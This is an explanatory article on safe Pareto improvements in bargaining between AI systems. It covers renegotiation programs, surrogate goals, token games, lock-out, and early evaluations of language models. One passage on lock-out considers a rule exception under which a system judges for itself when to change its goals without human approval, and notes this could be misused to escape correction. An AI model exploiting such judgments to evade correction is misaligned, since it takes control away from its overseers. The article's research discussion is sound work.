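A player therefore never loses by adding renegotiation code, provided that nobody punishes programs for including it. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain nobody will. They also assume that a player who expects neither gain nor loss will add the code anyway, which might not happen if writing and checking it takes a lot of work.

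### The minimum that renegotiation guarantees

The two proposals still have to match. In one of DiGiovanni and colleagues' examples, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting for their principals, who meet only if both assistants choose the same slot.

| Slot both choose | Principal 1 | Principal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Slot 3** | 1 | 1 |
| **No common slot** | 0 | 0 |

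If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, no meeting takes place. Slot 3 would be better for both principals than no meeting, but one assistant might still propose Slot 1 as the improvement while the other proposes Slot 2.

To avoid this, each program can list several outcomes it would accept. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule selects a shared outcome that no other shared outcome improves on for both players. The players have no reason to disagree about this rule, because they can adjust their lists to get the same result under a different one.

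Assistant 1 can safely add Slot 3 to its list. Principal 2 gets 1 from Slot 3, the same as from conceding Slot 1, so the addition gives Assistant 2 no reason to hold out. Adding a coin toss between Slots 1 and 2 would be riskier, because the toss is worth 2 to each principal and Assistant 2 might refuse Slot 1 to get it. The list also has to depend on the other assistant's list. Otherwise, an assistant that adds Slot 3 to avoid a clash might end up with it when it could have got something better.

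If both players reason this way, each gets at least as much as it would in the non-wasteful outcome it likes least. In the meeting example, that minimum is 1. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises the result and calls that outcome a player's "least preferred trade outcome". DiGiovanni describes the result as a guarantee that no agent does worse than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands.

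This guarantee protects against disaster but doesn't ensure a fair share. In the dispute over the successor's values, conceding fully could leave the other agent with all the influence. In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, the guarantee raises the result of a clash from 0 to 1 each, while both yielding would give 3 each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a stronger guarantee isn't possible in general, because some players will have beliefs that make them reject any further improvement.

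The guarantee requires each player to be certain of two things about the other.

- The other program responds to an offer to renegotiate as it would have responded to the default alone, unless it accepts the offer.
- If a player adds fallback outcomes like Slot 3 to its list, the other may respond by adding such outcomes to its own list, but makes no other changes.

A little doubt doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to offer Slot 3. Suppose the offer would turn a missed meeting into a gain of 1 in 30 per cent of cases. In some other cases, Assistant 2 would have conceded Slot 1 but now holds out for Slot 3, so Principal 1 loses 2. The offer is still worthwhile if this happens in less than 15 per cent of cases.

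DiGiovanni defends the required beliefs by imagining an agent that offers a fallback only to those who don't bargain harder against users of SPIs. Anyone who bargained harder would lose the fallback, so they would have no reason to. But the algorithm in the 2024 paper offers the fallback to any program that uses the same renegotiation procedure, however aggressively it renegotiates. DiGiovanni acknowledges that this invites exploitation. He expects a conditional offer to fix the problem but hasn't yet confirmed this formally.

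Another objection is that agents may judge each other by crude signs, such as whether they use SPIs at all. An agent that doesn't use them might then demand more from agents that do. The paper's framework also requires programs to verify how their opponents would have acted in other circumstances, which is difficult with a large neural network. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid this problem, because the other side would only have to verify the change in goals.

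The proofs also assume that agents commit independently of each other and know each other's payoffs. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds when one agent commits first, but DiGiovanni wants to check this more carefully. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* also leaves out private information and says that including it probably wouldn't change the conclusions about SPIs much. Baumann's model of threateners with hidden costs gives some reason for caution about that judgment.

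### When cheaper conflict raises demands

An SPI is safe for any fixed pair of strategies, but Kovařík's objection to surrogate goals applies here too, because making conflict less harmful gives people a reason to bargain harder. Suppose the players in Chicken agree to replace a crash with something milder. The table compares the outcomes if they keep tossing coins with the outcomes if they move to the new mixed-strategy equilibrium.

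| What a clash is worth to each | Average if they keep holding half the time | How often each holds in the new equilibrium | Average in the new equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2.00 | 50% | 2.00 |
| **0.5** | 2.13 | 67% | 1.67 |
| **1** | 2.25 | 100% | 1.00 |

When a clash is no worse than yielding, a player never does worse by holding than by yielding. Both players may then hold every time and each get a payoff of 1, half of what they averaged before the supposed improvement.

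The Demand Game avoids this problem among the delegates, because the commissions still treat rival claims as if they would lead to war. But a parliament could appoint a more aggressive commission, knowing that the country will no longer suffer a war. Other agents will therefore want some assurance before they take part in an SPI. DiGiovanni describes two possible conditions.

Suppose system A expects system B to take part in an SPI, and therefore demands 60 per cent of a resource instead of 50. A fixes this demand before finding out what B does.

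| A's expectation | What B does | A's demand |
|---|---|---|
| **B will take part** | Takes part | 60% |
| **B will take part** | Stays out | 60% |
| **B will stay out** | Stays out | 50% |

**Participation independence** means that A demands the same share whether or not B stays out. A satisfies this condition because it demands 60 per cent either way, so B can't get a better offer by staying out at the last moment.

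**Foreknowledge independence** means that A's demand is the same as if A had known beforehand that B would stay out. A violates this condition, because it would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known.

The violation can cause a conflict that would not otherwise have happened. If B demands 50 per cent and unexpectedly stays out of the SPI, the demands total 110 per cent and there is no SPI to make the conflict less harmful. If A had not counted on the SPI, both would have demanded half. B would also have a reason to become known as a system that never takes part, since this would bring A's demand back down to 50 per cent.

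When agents commit simultaneously, participation independence and the beliefs described earlier are together enough for each agent to prefer the SPI. DiGiovanni reports that some researchers also consider foreknowledge independence important, though the exact argument for it is less clear and both definitions are provisional.

Foreknowledge independence is probably harder for a developer to satisfy, because it covers decisions made long before any negotiation. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who will hand their resources to an AI system in 20 years. The condition fails if they make riskier decisions in the meantime because they are counting on surrogate goals. Adopting the surrogate goal first would help, as Oesterheld argued in his reply to Kovařík.

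### Disagreement over which improvement to use

Principals may also want different SPIs. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the Demand Game with another pair of unarmed claims, under which Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert. Aliceland would like this outcome to replace war, while Bobbesia would prefer the original SPI. If each insists on its own version, they have to bargain again and may still end up at war.

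Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal can accept any safe Pareto improvement (SPI) the other side demands, as long as it can't be safely improved further. If peaceful annexation gives Aliceland 2 and Bobbesia 0, Bobbesia is still better off by 3 than in a war. Accepting such demands rewards a demanding opponent, but here the parties disagree only about how to share the savings from avoiding war. The lists used by renegotiation programs require less generosity, because a player need not accept an outcome that gives the other more than the guaranteed minimum, but the players may leave some of the savings unclaimed.

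Even with only one SPI available, a principal might prefer to give other instructions. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs, and DiGiovanni restates it. An SPI in the Demand Game is at least as good as letting the commissions play the original game, but the proof doesn't compare it with any other instructions. Suppose Aliceland is confident that Bobbesia will back down from a country that is certain to claim the desert. Aliceland could then order its commission to claim with an army and expect a payoff of 2 every time. Under the SPI, Aliceland would average only 1 if the commissions claim a quarter of the time.

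Renegotiation programs might close the gap because a player can add them to any strategy, not just to the usual one. Aliceland could give its aggressive order and add an offer to renegotiate if Bobbesia had given the same order. The remaining question is whether adding the offer makes Bobbesia bargain harder, which again depends on the beliefs about punishment.

### Commitments that others can check afterwards

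The parliaments' plan works only if outsiders can see what the commissions are trying to achieve. That is difficult when the decision-makers also have a stake in the result. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for SPIs that require only promises about visible behaviour, so that others can tell afterwards whether everyone complied.

Sometimes one side can bring about a safe Pareto improvement by giving up an option. In one example, Alice, a contract lawyer, is negotiating with Bob and can hide loopholes in the fine print. Bob protects himself by insisting on a simple contract, which is less flexible and therefore worse for both of them. If Alice promises their friends that she won't use loopholes, and would lose their respect by breaking the promise, Bob can accept a flexible contract. Each one's payoff then rises by exactly 1, however much each demands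 in the rest of the negotiation.

Players can also settle a dispute with a token game. They write down choices that have no direct effect, reveal them at the same time, and then take the actions they agreed on beforehand for that combination of choices. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe two countries that both want control of a sea passage opened by melting ice. Each will claim only the disputed part, because claiming the whole passage alone would cause international outrage. Each must still choose whether to send its navy or make an announcement.

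| Choices | Payoffs in the real dispute | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both announce** | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| **Only the first sends its navy** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **Only the second sends its navy** | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **Both send navies** | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each token payoff is 0.6 times the real one, plus 2. The two games therefore have the same structure, and the countries should make the same choices in both. To produce the payoffs of 5 and 2, they jointly claim the whole passage and draw lots to decide which one sends its navy. The first country wins the draw two times in three. It gets 8 if it wins and −1 if it loses, for an average of 5.

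To produce −4 each, the two countries toss a coin between a peaceful settlement, worth 2 each, and a naval war, worth −10 each. An observer could easily see whether they followed the result, but if the result was war, both would want to ignore it. If they expected to be allowed to ignore it, choosing the navy would be at least as good as announcing, whatever the other country did, and the token game would no longer have the same structure. An outside authority would have to be willing to make them fight. The parliaments in the Demand Game don't have this problem, because the imaginary war affects only their commissions' pay.

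Token games also can't help in the Demand Game itself. The outcomes in which one country gets 2 and the other gets 0 are already Pareto-optimal, so an SPI has to leave them unchanged. A token game can only rescale and shift each country's payoffs, and no rescaling or shift other than leaving the payoffs alone keeps both 2 and 0 in place, so war stays at −3. The same reasoning rules out a token game for Chicken with the payoffs used earlier.

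A third method works in both games but requires players to be more open. If all players can prove what they would otherwise have done, they can promise to replace any wasteful result with a better one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that a player might prove this if it had already decided to follow a public figure or the advice in a forthcoming paper. Renegotiation programs do something similar by reading each other's defaults.

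| Method | What others must be able to check | Whether an SPI exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing the delegates' options and payoffs** | The delegates' instructions and motives | NP-complete to decide |
| **Giving up options** | That nobody used them | NP-complete to decide |
| **Token game with lotteries** | The choices, the draw and the final actions | Decidable in polynomial time |
| **All players reveal their defaults** | What each player would have done | Yes, if the players might otherwise reach a wasteful outcome |

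### How early decisions can rule out an SPI

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems would probably use SPIs without special help, since all sides benefit. But he doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, because people or early AI systems might first make SPIs impossible. He calls this lock-out, which can happen in two ways.

A developer could destroy the other side's reason to take part in a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), for instance by training a system that demands more from anyone who is willing to soften a conflict. A developer might also lose the chance to agree on an SPI by waiting too long, if agreement turns out to be harder once one side has committed.

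Developers can also leave a system unable to carry out an SPI even if everyone wants it. Suppose they forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval, to keep it from drifting from what they intended. If a war between AI systems then kills all humans, nobody is left to give approval, and the surviving system can never adopt a surrogate goal.

DiGiovanni proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult any human, and thinks it would add little risk of misaligned behaviour. But the exception weakens a rule that supports corrigibility. The system would have to judge for itself whether people were out of reach and whether the new goal was only a surrogate, and it could misuse both judgements to escape correction. Developers could reduce this risk by approving a specific surrogate goal in advance, along with a test for when the system may adopt it.

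Developers could avoid lock-out by delaying irreversible commitments, but a commitment race puts pressure on them to commit first. Adding a renegotiation clause might let them commit early and still avoid lock-out, because the clause leaves the demand in place and changes only what happens if that demand is incompatible with another party's.

### Testing current models

The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun testing whether language models make mistakes that could lead to lock-out. DiGiovanni's agenda, published in April 2026, lists several kinds of these mistakes.

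- A model recommends or makes a commitment that would prevent a later SPI, including when a user asks for one.
- It fails to suggest an SPI in a situation where one is clearly advisable.
- It receives an explanation of SPIs but still misidentifies them.
- It rejects an SPI because it is confused about the other side's incentives.
- It makes a high-stakes decision without looking for such options, despite having the time and tools to do so.

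The tests are meant to count only clear errors, because a model can have good reasons to reject an SPI. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives more detail on how to conduct the tests and which mistakes are clear enough to count. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the group has posted a brief report on its first tests of models' willingness to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, and is building a benchmark for reasoning about SPIs. The update gives no figures for how often models made such commitments.

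The agenda gives only an informal impression of how well models reason about the subject. Its researchers found early 2026 models mostly poor at it, even with a lot of background material, though useful for some conceptual tasks. Newer models may do better. DiGiovanni also warns that clear mistakes may appear in only a small share of high-stakes bargaining situations, and that results from current models may not carry over to later ones.

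He plans to move from simple conversations to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and then to simulations such as Payne's Project Kahn. Models in that simulation could not bind themselves, so researchers could use it to test whether models propose less destructive ways for negotiations to fail, but not whether they would make commitments that rule those out. To test that, researchers would have to let the models make an irreversible commitment and compare how often they choose it with and without the option of a renegotiation clause.
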